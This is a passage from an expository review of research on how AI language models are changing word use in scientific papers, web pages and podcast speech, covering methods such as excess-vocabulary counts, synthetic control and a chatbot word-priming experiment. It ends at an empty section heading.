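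These figures are far above earlier ones. For abstracts from 2024, the new method gives 31 per cent, while studies that used the plain gap found 12 to 16 per cent. A 2026 study by Siler of 7.3 million articles from four publishers falls in between for 2025, with 57 per cent. When Lee tried the new method on the Korean abstracts, it gave 72 per cent for 2026, more than twice the lower bound of 33. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some support from a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70 per cent of researchers said they used models to help them write, but other surveys have found much lower shares. Lee also relays an objection by Topaz and Bahl that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use models. Calibration would require recent papers whose authors' use of models is known, and simulations are no substitute because they assume that the projection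 of human usage is right. It seems safe to say that most new biomedical papers contain some text that a model wrote or edited, but the figure of 89 per cent is much less certain.

### Full texts and differences between fields

In the MDPI study, Thelwall and Kousha checked about 1.25 million articles from many fields for 80 terms. The table lists some of these terms with the percentage of articles that contain each one.

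| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| underscores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| crucial | 29.8 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| thus | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

Thelwall and Kousha included "thus" in their list of 80 AI-typical terms because ChatGPT suggested it when they asked for such terms. But the word has become less common, and they suspect that models avoid it. Thirty of the 80 terms were less common in 2025 than in 2024.

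The table also shows that a single word proves little about a single paper. About half of the 2025 articles with "crucial" would have contained it at the 2021 rate, so a reviewer who took the word as a sign of AI would be wrong about half the time. By contrast, the 2021 rate accounts for only 3 per cent of the articles with "underscores".

The average rise across all 80 terms from 2021 to 2025 was 12 points in the journal *Information*, around 5 in many life science journals, and 2 in the physics journal *Universe*. Social science, environmental science and electronic engineering were among the fields with the larger rises. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that models may be less useful for papers full of formulas, which are hard to translate.

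An earlier study by the same researchers, *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025), ranked the fields differently. It tracked 12 terms in six databases and found the fastest growth in science and engineering, with much slower growth in the social sciences and humanities. The two studies cover different journals, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice between percentage growth and percentage points. In mathematics, "delve" rose more than thirtyfold between 2022 and 2024, from 0.02 to 0.72 per cent of publications. Yet publications in the arts and humanities, where the word was more common to begin with, still used it more than twice as often. Mathematics therefore ranks near the top by percentage growth but at the bottom in Liang and colleagues' estimate. Percentage points, or an estimated share of text, better indicate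 how much model-influenced prose people in a field read.

Kousha and Thelwall also compared each term with a more traditional near-synonym, to check whether scientists were just writing longer abstracts or had new things to say. From 2022 to 2024, use of "delve" grew by 1,360 per cent and "investigate" by 9 per cent. "Underscore" grew by 1,062 per cent and "highlight" by 85 per cent. The real contrast may be larger, because some of the traditional words are themselves AI-typical. One of them, "enhance", became the most common of the 80 terms in the MDPI study.

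### The wider web

Few people read scientific papers, so the web is a better guide to how much AI text the public sees. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined 490,000 English-language pages, with 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 snapshots that the nonprofit archive Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. A program from the detection company Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or substantial editing.

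In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed such signs. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, and among those with a publication date after its release the figure was 35 per cent. Pew Research Center reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection, so the 35 per cent may not hold for undated pages from the same period. But Dolezal and colleagues also found 35 per cent for newly published websites in a separate study using the Internet Archive. AI text was about twice as common on .com addresses as on .org, and rare on .edu and .gov.

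The detector makes mistakes. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from 2021 and 2022, when almost none can have been AI text. On a subset of 62,370 pages, it agreed with Pangram's more accurate commercial detector 96 per cent of the time, but two detectors flagging pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed roughly 90 per cent of the time because people wrote most of the pages. These errors matter more for judging a single page than for following a trend.

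Bestvater and colleagues also counted four writing habits on pages from after ChatGPT's release. These counts, shown here per 10,000 words, don't depend on the detector. "Negative parallelism" is the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction.

| Half-year | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 2023, second | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
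| 2024, first | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| 2024, second | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| 2025, first | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025, second | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| 2026, first | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Bestvater and colleagues measure the changes from the first row and find that AI vocabulary more than doubled, negative parallelism nearly tripled, em dashes about doubled and Oxford commas rose by 63 per cent. But the first row is probably the least reliable, because only pages from the previous few months could qualify for it. Measured from the second row, AI vocabulary rose by only about a fifth and negative parallelism by a quarter, while em dashes still more than doubled.

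The frequency of AI vocabulary has changed little since early 2024. It fell slightly in the first half of 2026, as did negative parallelism, but a single half-year is too short to show that AI vocabulary has peaked. Oxford commas and em dashes kept becoming more common, even though OpenAI had reduced em dashes in its newer models. This may be because the web also contains text from older models and from other companies' models.

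### Model text or changed habits?

A rising count of AI-typical words is good evidence that people meet AI style, the second link in the loop, but much weaker evidence for the third, that their own language has changed. Kobak and colleagues state that their method can't tell whether writers borrowed these words or used a model directly, and they expect borrowing to be a much smaller and slower effect.

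Several details support them. One is the speed of the changes in both directions. The share of MDPI articles with "delve" doubled in 2024 and then fell by more than half in 2025, which looks more like a change in the tools, or in how carefully authors edit, than a change in what a million scientists would naturally write. (Some words had already begun to fall back on a preprint server in 2024, soon after people pointed them out, as Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found.)

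AI-typical words also tend to appear together. Kousha and Thelwall checked 2.4 million biomedical full texts and found that 7.5 per cent of papers containing "delve" in 2022 also contained "underscore", compared with 59 per cent in 2024. Part of this increase occurred because "underscore" had become several times more common overall, but the correlation between the two words also rose, from 0.02 to 0.31. Such a close connection would come from models drafting whole passages rather than from writers picking up a word here and there.

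In the Korean abstracts, too, some words are replacing others. In 2026 the older verb *salpyeoboda* ("examine") appeared in 7.3 per cent of the abstracts that contained a word whose use was rising and in 12.7 per cent of the others. Lee interprets this as a change of register across whole documents, though the same difference would appear if an author had adopted the entire register. Lee also had five models write abstracts. The only Korean model, released in late 2024, tended to use the words that had peaked in real abstracts that year, so the vocabulary seems to change with each generation of models.

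This evidence suggests that most of the surplus comes from direct use of models, but it doesn't measure borrowing. Thelwall and Kousha think that some authors, especially outside English-speaking countries, may now use these words because they have seen them so often. If borrowing becomes common, the surplus will no longer give a lower bound on model use, because it will also include words from people who never used a model. Speech, which Yakura and colleagues studied, is a better place to look for borrowing.

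The other doubt is that some trends began before ChatGPT. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, compared 135 supposedly AI-typical terms with 84 ordinary phrases from medical papers. The AI-typical terms began to rise in 2020 and accelerated in 2023 and 2024, while the ordinary phrases stayed fairly level. Matsui mentions two possible causes of the early rise, the translation service DeepL and the writing assistant Grammarly, which both became popular in those years.

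The early rise may partly reflect how Matsui chose the terms. Many were on the list because earlier studies had found that they became more common after ChatGPT, and a list chosen this way will tend to include some words that were already on the rise. In the MDPI articles, however, 61 of the 80 terms became less common between 2021 and 2022. The excess-vocabulary method also accounts for a steady rise by projecting it forward, so an existing trend could create a false surplus only if it happened to speed up after 2022. That could easily be true of a few words, but it is a poor explanation for hundreds of unrelated ones that sped up together.

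### When human reference text contains AI text

Every method described here compares new text with text that researchers take to be human. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes how that comparison could go wrong. An author drafts a passage with one model and has a second model rewrite it until the usual signs of AI are gone. An editor accepts the result, it appears under the author's name, and someone later includes it in a collection of human writing. Fırat Mıhcı, the computational linguist whose study TechRadar reports, says the disguise then becomes "part of the answer key", meaning the examples of human writing that researchers compare new text with.

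Mıhcı counted AI-associated words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022 their frequency rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but hardly at all in mathematics. These counts agree with the larger studies, but they don't measure how much AI text has been disguised. A rewriting tool that works removes the words Mıhcı counted, so the rise must come mostly from undisguised text. Mıhcı also founded a company called HumanizeMy.ai and has a commercial interest in the subject. Giray (2026), in *AI humanizers and the crisis of information integrity*, attributes the use of rewriting tools in science partly to authors trying to comply with rules that limit the percentage of AI text.

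Undisguised AI text in a reference collection does harm too, and the mixture formula shows how much. If a fraction c of the supposedly human text really comes from a model, the method will report

(α − c) / (1 − c)

instead of the true share α. Suppose models wrote 40 per cent of the new text and 20 per cent of the reference text. The estimate would then be 25 per cent. If the reference text contained as much AI writing as the new text, the estimate would be zero, however much AI writing there was. Disguised text would have a different effect, because its word frequencies match neither source.

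Liang and colleagues keep AI text out of their human reference by taking samples from 2020, and Kobak and colleagues do so by projecting from 2021 and 2022. But the way people write without AI keeps changing, and a reference that stops in 2022 can't include later changes. A detector trained on old samples may therefore flag unaided writing that has moved towards AI style. Newer samples would include these changes but also AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues concede that a linear trend fitted to 2018 to 2022 becomes a less reliable guide to human writing the further they extend it.

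## AI-typical words in unscripted speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have internalised AI-typical words, because nobody can paste a model's words into it. But people rarely use these words when they talk. Anderson and colleagues found "delve" about three times per million words in science and technology podcasts from before 2022, so a study needs a very large amount of speech to detect a change.

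Yakura and colleagues have the largest collection of speech. The 2024 version of their paper examined academic talks on YouTube, and most press coverage repeats its figures. The July 2026 version is a much stronger study that focuses on podcasts and adds an experiment. It keeps the talks, now numbering 360,445, only as a supplementary check, because academics often read from a script or notes.

### Finding spontaneous talk

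Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. To remove monologues, they used software to check ten minutes from the middle of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges. Scripted exchanges, such as two hosts reading a news bulletin, would still pass that check, so three coders who did not know the study's purpose rated how spontaneous clips from 399 episodes sounded. They based their ratings only on slips such as fillers, repetitions, hesitations and wrong words, with about five slips in 30 seconds marking the line between scripted and spontaneous speech. The coders agreed closely, and the researchers used their ratings to train a program that was right about 90 per cent of the time on episodes not used in training. This filtering left 824,634 spontaneous episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

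They also transcribed every episode with the same software, because "um" had suddenly become more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably when YouTube changed its transcription program. A plain count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift, a programming language, a banking network and a NASA telescope, so they used a language model to check the occurrences of the highest-scoring words and remove those with the wrong sense.

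### Measuring which words ChatGPT favours

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues gave human-written scientific abstracts to three early GPT models and asked the models to polish, improve or clarify them. For each word they compared the share of abstracts that contained it before editing (p_human) and afterwards (p_GPT):

GPT score = ln(p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)) − ln(p_human / (1 − p_human))

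The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which editing multiplies the odds that an abstract contains the word. If 1 per cent of the human abstracts contain a word and 10 per cent of the edited ones do, the odds are 11 times higher and the score is 2.4. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means editing raised its odds more than fiftyfold. Nobody knows which models and requests people used, so Yakura and colleagues computed the score for 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

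They then looked at 3,535 words that were common enough in podcasts to follow month by month. (They counted "delves" and "delving" together with "delve".)

### Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

A word may become more common after November 2022 for reasons that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. To allow for this, Yakura and colleagues used synthetic control, a method that economists developed for judging policies such as California's tobacco control programme. There is only one California, so the economists compared it with a weighted mixture of other states that had followed the same course before the programme began. Yakura and colleagues did the same with words:

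1. For each month, they calculated the share of episodes containing "delve" and put it on a logarithmic scale.
2. They looked for other words to compare it with, called donors. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, since a speaker who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less. They also kept only the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores nearest zero, which ChatGPT was least likely to have affected.
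3. From these they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar course before ChatGPT's release.
4. They gave each donor a weight of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average followed "delve" as closely as possible until 30 November 2022.
5. They continued the same weighted average after that date. It serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

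The estimated effect in month t is the gap between the two:

gap(t) = y_delve(t) − Σ w_j × y_j(t)

Here y is a word's use on the logarithmic scale and w_j is the weight of donor j. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the largest weights went to "arc" (24 per cent), "dose" (20), "convey" (16), "trauma" (12) and "Mars" (11). These words are connected with "delve" only because their popularity had moved in a similar way, and the method assumes that this similarity would have continued.

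### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table gives the estimated gap for "delve" in each kind of podcast, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. "General sample" means podcasts sampled regardless of topic.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
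| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The rise in AI-typical words is clear in science and technology, probable in education and business, and not detectable in sports or in the general sample. One would expect this order if people who read and write about technology encountered AI text first. Because the general sample shows no detectable rise, the evidence for a change in ordinary people's speech is weak.

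To see how easily such a gap could arise by chance, Yakura and colleagues ran placebo tests. They treated each of the 100 donors in turn as if it were the word that ChatGPT had affected, built a synthetic control for it, and divided the size of its gap after the release by the size before. None of the 100 had a ratio as large as that of "delve" in science and technology podcasts. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons. When they changed how they chose and weighted the donors, the p-value stayed between 0.01 and 0.09. The 0.09 came from a version with ten donors, for which it is the lowest possible value. The rise was almost the same without the ten shows that used "delve" most, so a few heavy users did not cause it.

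The gap was widest around the middle of 2024 and then closed. By then many people knew "delve" as a sign of AI, which may have led speakers to avoid it. Newer models also added the word less often. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts from a preprint server, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 lowered them to 0.7 times the human level.

It is less certain that "delve" has fallen below the level it would have had without ChatGPT. In science and technology the estimate is 15 per cent below that level, but the interval includes zero. The interval excludes zero only in the general sample, where "delve" had not clearly risen. Sports podcasts show a similar pattern. People may well avoid a word they never took up. But the donor weights were chosen to fit the years before 2023, and by 2026 the donors may no longer match the level "delve" would have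 had.

### Other words that ChatGPT favours

For each of the 3,535 words, Yakura and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gap and allowed it to bend at ChatGPT's release:

gap(t) = α + β_pre × t + β_post × (years since release)

The last term is zero before the release, so β_post measures how much the slope changed. Among the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, the slope rose for 28 and fell for 8. Of the statistically clear changes, 13 were increases and 2 were decreases. The average change for the 36 words was +0.030, compared with +0.004 for the whole vocabulary, and the average for random sets of 36 words seldom exceeded +0.013. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

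"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than they used to be, even after "delve" had fallen back. "Underscore" became much more common in scientific papers but less common in the podcasts, so a word that spreads in writing doesn't necessarily spread in speech.

The average effect is modest. The slopes are in log10 frequency per year, so +0.030 is a rise of about 11 per cent after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the median word in this group peaked about 50 per cent above its counterfactual, but that figure measures each word at its highest point. Both increases are small compared with the models' own overuse, since editing by the models multiplied the odds of each of the ten top-scoring words by at least twelve.

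A further placebo test moved the assumed release date month by month. For 28 earlier dates, all at least 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, the average change among the 36 words was close to zero. It was +0.033 at the true date and peaked at +0.042 with an assumed date of September 2023. A late peak is reasonable if people picked up the words gradually, but it would also fit some other influence that began during 2023.

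### Podcasts compared with synonyms, and conference talks

In a much smaller study with a simpler design, Anderson and colleagues collected 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, including *Radiolab*, *EconTalk* and *Lex Fridman*. They took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, so the mix of podcasts stayed the same. In the larger study, the mix could change from year to year, which was a possible source of error. They started with 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, but 14 of them never occurred, which shows how rare this vocabulary is in conversation. For comparison, they tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

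Use of the 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23 per cent on average, a statistically clear change. Use of their synonyms rose by about 3 per cent, which could be chance. The change varied widely between the AI-associated words, as this selection shows.

| Word | Before 2022, per million words | After 2022, per million words | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.5 | 3.5 | +141% | yes |
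| boast | 0.8 | 2.0 | +140% | yes |
| delve | 2.9 | 4.3 | +47% | no |
| align | 18.8 | 25.6 | +37% | yes |
| significant | 39.7 | 46.6 | +17% | yes |
| realm | 22.3 | 18.3 | −18% | yes |
| crucial | 19.1 | 14.4 | −25% | yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.2 | 1.9 | −41% | no |

The figure for "delve" is very close to the 44 per cent that Yakura and colleagues estimated for the same kind of podcast. It is weak evidence on its own, because it represents a rise from about 31 uses to about 50. "Boast" rose in both studies. Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may have risen because podcasters were talking about aligning AI with human values.

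"Crucial" and "groundbreaking" are harder to explain, since both rose in the larger study. One possible reason is that Yakura and colleagues compare a word's frequency with a counterfactual, so a word that was already declining can count as rising if it falls more slowly than expected. The two studies also cover different podcasts, and the smaller one depends heavily on *Lex Fridman*. Although the numbers of episodes match, that show's episodes grew longer, and its share of all the words rose from 21 to 31 per cent.

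In speech, "delve" rose by less than half, compared with a roughly tenfold increase in MDPI articles, and "crucial" may not have risen at all. Anderson and colleagues conclude from this difference that direct use of models probably caused most of the increase in writing. Kobak and colleagues had supposed this, but the written evidence left the question open.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine learning conferences. They counted eight words that Geng and Trotta had already linked to ChatGPT, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive". At one of the conferences, ICML, these words became more frequent after 2022 in both the abstracts and the talks, though less so in the talks. To test whether the rise was unusual, the researchers compared the eight words with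 other sets of words of similar frequency. The rise was 3.4 standard deviations above the average for those sets in the abstracts and 5.8 in the talks, where the figure is higher because the other words varied less. Programs that detect AI text found no difference between talks from before and after ChatGPT.

These talks are a weaker test of internalisation than podcasts. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, researchers may have used a model to prepare their slides or script. Even a speaker who talks freely is likely to repeat words from the paper, which a model may have introduced. The talks also came with the conferences' own subtitles, which usually spelled the same word "ok" in 2021 and 2022 and "okay" in 2023 and 2024. Yakura and colleagues avoided such changes in transcription by using the same software throughout.

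### Other explanations for the change in speech

Events other than ChatGPT's release also changed which words people used in this period. When Yakura and colleagues ranked words purely by how clearly their use had changed, "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus" showed the steepest falls, while "gpu", "python" and "vector" were among the words that rose. The end of the pandemic and the boom in machine learning explain these changes, but not the changes in "boast" or "meticulous", which aren't tied to a particular subject.

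A change in register is a more serious alternative explanation. Many of the words that ChatGPT favours are formal, while the donor words, chosen for GPT scores near zero, may be less formal. If science and technology podcasts began to invite more academics in 2023, formal words would have risen together, and the synthetic control would not have accounted for the shift. The study by Anderson and colleagues makes this less likely because it follows the same podcasts and many of its synonyms are also formal, although the guests on those podcasts still changed.

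Some of the words may also come from scripts. Yakura and colleagues judged spontaneity from the middle of each episode but counted a word if it occurred anywhere in the episode. A host might read out an introduction written by ChatGPT that contains "delve", then talk freely for an hour. Anderson and colleagues say that adverts and prepared questions are also hard to remove, but make up only a small part of each episode. Even a small part could be enough to affect the results for a rare word. In their podcasts "delve" occurred about once in every 21 episodes before 2022, so one extra use in about every 48 episodes would raise its frequency by 44 per cent. Scripts could even account for the later fall, since newer models use the word less. An easy test would be to count only the words spoken in the middle of each episode.

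Synthetic control assumes that ChatGPT had no effect on the donor words, but ChatGPT could in principle affect every word in the language. If it led people to say the donor words more often, the estimate is too low, and if less often, too high. Yakura and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but argue that a difference between words that ChatGPT favours and words that it treats neutrally would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. Their argument holds for the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

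Anderson and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, and think models may only have sped up a rise that began before ChatGPT. The synthetic control accounts for a steady earlier trend, and the test with earlier dates found no similar acceleration before ChatGPT, but neither rules out a natural change that happened to speed up in 2023. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years and record how much AI text each one encounters to settle the matter. Neither podcast study has data on whether its speakers used ChatGPT.

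All the speech in these studies is English, and podcast hosts and guests are unusual in that they talk in public and often follow technology. Anderson and colleagues suspect that an analysis of rural sermons would show no change. Yakura and colleagues can't test this with their larger study, because they dropped religious podcasts after finding that only 16 per cent contained real dialogue.

### Why a chatbot's words might stick

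When two people refer to the same thing several times, they tend to settle on the same word for it. Psychologists call this lexical alignment or lexical entrainment, and they disagree about its cause. *When conceptual pacts are broken* considers two explanations. Speakers may follow a precedent, because they have come to associate the object with a word, or they may have formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to see the object in a certain way. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* describes a related disagreement about whether speakers repeat a word because they have just heard it and it comes to mind more easily, or because they expect it to help the listener.

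The cause matters for a feedback loop because a pact with a chatbot should lose its force when the chat ends, whereas a word that comes to mind more easily could turn up in any later conversation. The lasting effect is called entrenchment. Each encounter with a word strengthens its place in long-term memory a little and makes the person more likely to use it later. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar process in which words "seep in" through repeated exposure, even if the speaker would not have chosen them.

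People repeated computers' words long before ChatGPT. In five experiments reported in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, by Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, participants took turns naming pictures with a partner. The researchers told them the partner was a person or a computer, but a script produced all the replies. Participants tended to repeat the partner's words in both typed and spoken exchanges. In *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Pickering, Branigan and colleagues (2010) concluded that people align their language even more with computers than with other people, partly because they want to be sure of being understood. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses this tendency to explain why speakers have picked up ChatGPT's words. But repeating a computer's words was sensible when computers understood very little, and people have less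 reason to do it with a chatbot that understands almost any wording.

Real conversations with ChatGPT support that doubt. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed chats in eight languages and measured how much more likely one side is to use a word or type of word right after the other side has used it:

convergence = P(B uses it, given that A just did) − P(B uses it)

In English, ChatGPT's users were on average about 14 percentage points more likely to use a common noun just after ChatGPT had used it, similar to the 10 to 13 points for people talking to each other. Some of this must come from keeping to the same topic. ChatGPT repeated its users' nouns far more than the reverse, with an increase of about 44 points. Blevins found the same imbalance in all eight languages, although the comparison with human conversations covers only English.

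Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) found in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* that students of German reused more of a voice model's language than of a classmate's. The 78 students looked for differences between pictures, once with each partner. The model's grammatical patterns also influenced them more strongly, even after an adjustment for how much it talked. But the model spoke fluent German and the classmates were learners, so a fluent human partner might have had the same effect. Scheinberg and colleagues treat the reuse as short-term alignment and don't claim that it lasts.

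### An experiment with everyday synonyms

Yakura and colleagues tested whether people use a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. They preregistered the study, recruited 500 people online, and kept 496 after excluding those with colour vision deficiency. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw six pictures and asked a chatbot built on GPT-4o questions to find out which one it was describing. After choosing, they described the correct picture aloud.

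For each participant, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", "fix" and "repair", or "cracked" and "fractured". Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imaginary future player.

| Stage | Used the word when the chatbot had used it | Used the word when the chatbot had used its synonym |
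|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| After the puzzles, with new pictures | 58% | 23% |

If the chatbot's choice of words had made no difference, the two percentages in each row would have been about equal. The gap after the puzzles was 36 percentage points before rounding. That gap is between people whom the chatbot pushed in opposite directions, so the average shift from a person's usual habits was probably closer to half that. The rows don't add up to 100 because some people used both words or neither.

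At the end, participants saw the two words side by side and chose which they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect was larger in speech, where about 72 per cent of the descriptions that used one of the two words used the chatbot's. The forced choice may still matter for AI training, because it resembles the choices that raters make. Only 15 participants (3 per cent) had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary, so hardly anyone can have been imitating it on purpose.

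Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot's wording must have caused the difference. For these participants and these words, that answers the objection that ChatGPT merely anticipates changes people were going to make anyway. It is less clear that the words had become entrenched. Three minutes is a short time, and participants thought they were still playing the same game, with similar pictures, so they may have treated the chatbot's words as the proper terms for it. Yakura and colleagues call the result an early signal. A second session a week later, on a different task, would be a much better test of whether the words had stuck.

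The experiment also made borrowing easier than it usually is. Its word pairs were familiar and equally formal, so switching from "couch" to "sofa" wouldn't sound odd, whereas a person who says "delve" to a friend may sound pompous. Each word came up in four of the 12 rounds, far more often than a user would meet "meticulous" in an ordinary chat. The researchers told the chatbot to keep to its own word even when the participant used the other one. In the real chats that Blevins studied, ChatGPT tended to adopt the user's word instead, which would give the user fewer new words to pick up.

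### A few models and many listeners

An ordinary speaker talks to a limited circle, and different circles favour different words. A few AI models, by contrast, expose everyone to much the same preferences. Yakura and colleagues compare these models to broadcasters and call the arrangement hub and spoke.

They illustrate the argument with a simulation called a noisy voter model. Each of its 2,000 speakers is connected to about six others and prefers one of two synonyms. At the start, 10 per cent prefer the first. The program repeatedly picks a random speaker, who usually copies the preference of a random neighbour. Once in 200 times, the speaker instead gets a fresh preference, which has a 10 per cent chance of being the first synonym. These resets keep pulling the population back towards its starting point.

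Yakura and colleagues then added a hub that always uses the first synonym and connected it to between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the speakers. For comparison, they ran the simulation with an ordinary speaker who also always used that synonym but had only the usual six connections. The hub raised the synonym's use far more than this speaker did. It also influenced speakers it wasn't connected to, because its listeners passed the word on. If this happens outside the simulation, a podcaster who has never opened ChatGPT could still pick up "meticulous" from a guest who uses the chatbot every day.

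The result follows largely from the set-up, since a hub with 200 listeners should spread a word further than a speaker with six. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it can't show how strong the effect is, because Yakura and colleagues did not fit its numbers to data about real conversations. The simulated hub also never changes its preference, whereas OpenAI's newer models largely stopped using "delve". And the simulated speakers copy a word regardless of its source, but by 2024 many real speakers had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT.

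## Whether AI assistance makes writers more alike

A group's average style can change without its members becoming more alike. Suppose four writers' sentences average 10, 15, 25 and 30 words. The mean is 20, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 62.5. If all four add five words to every sentence, the mean rises to 25 but the variance stays the same. If each writer's average instead moves halfway towards 20, the mean stays at 20 but the variance falls to about 15.6.

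Only the second change is homogenisation. A reader who knew the four writers could still tell them apart by sentence length after the first change, but would find this harder after the second.

Counts of AI-typical words measure average use, which can rise while the variation between articles also grows. If a share p of articles contains a word, the variance between articles is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. In the MDPI articles that Thelwall and Kousha studied, the share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8 to 22.8 per cent, so the variance rose from 0.008 to 0.176. The articles became less alike in this respect because more of them used the word but most still didn't.

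The widest evidence on languages other than English also measures average word frequency, which can't show whether individual writers have become more alike. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* took the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most in each language and compared their frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, by 89 per cent in Romanian and 71 per cent in German, and less common in the other eight. On average they rose by 15 per cent, while comparison words fell by 4.5 per cent. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 languages, so models may be pushing different languages towards the same ideas. The paper also cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues, which found more model-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

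### The spread of styles since 2018

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured the spread directly in three studies of seven collections totaling more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026.

The first study covers three collections of texts from January 2018 onward: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary, such as the number of different words divided by the total, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure and averaged the five variances. They then fitted a line to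 the monthly averages, allowing it to jump when OpenAI released ChatGPT and change slope afterwards.

| Collection | Trend in variance before release | Jump at release | Change in trend after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | falling | none detectable | faster fall |
| Reddit stories | no clear trend | none detectable | fall |
| Patch news | slight rise | large drop | fall, barely significant |

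The abstracts had been growing more alike for years, and after ChatGPT's release their variance fell nearly three times as fast. The sudden drop at Patch probably has some other cause, since few contributors could have been using ChatGPT to write in its first weeks. The Patch data also end in November 2023, only a year after the release.

Sourati and colleagues next used a detector to estimate the share of AI text in each month, and tested whether that share helped predict later changes in the variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test uses 20 months of history for both series, so it fits 41 coefficients to 62 months of data.

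Average complexity rose in all three collections while its spread fell. Part of the fall in spread could have come from texts becoming more even in length, since several of the measures depend on length.

Even a real fall in the spread doesn't show that people changed how they write on their own. If a share s of a collection comes from models, the total variance is

(1 − s) × V_human + s × V_AI + s(1 − s) × d²

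where V_human and V_AI are the variances within each kind of text and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose V_human is 100, V_AI is 50 and models write 30 per cent of the texts. If the averages are equal, the total variance is 85, a fall of 15 per cent with no change in human writing. If the averages differ by 10, the total is 106, so the collection becomes more varied even though the AI texts are more alike. A trend in the total therefore depends on how many people use models as well as on what models do to style.

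### What rewriting removes

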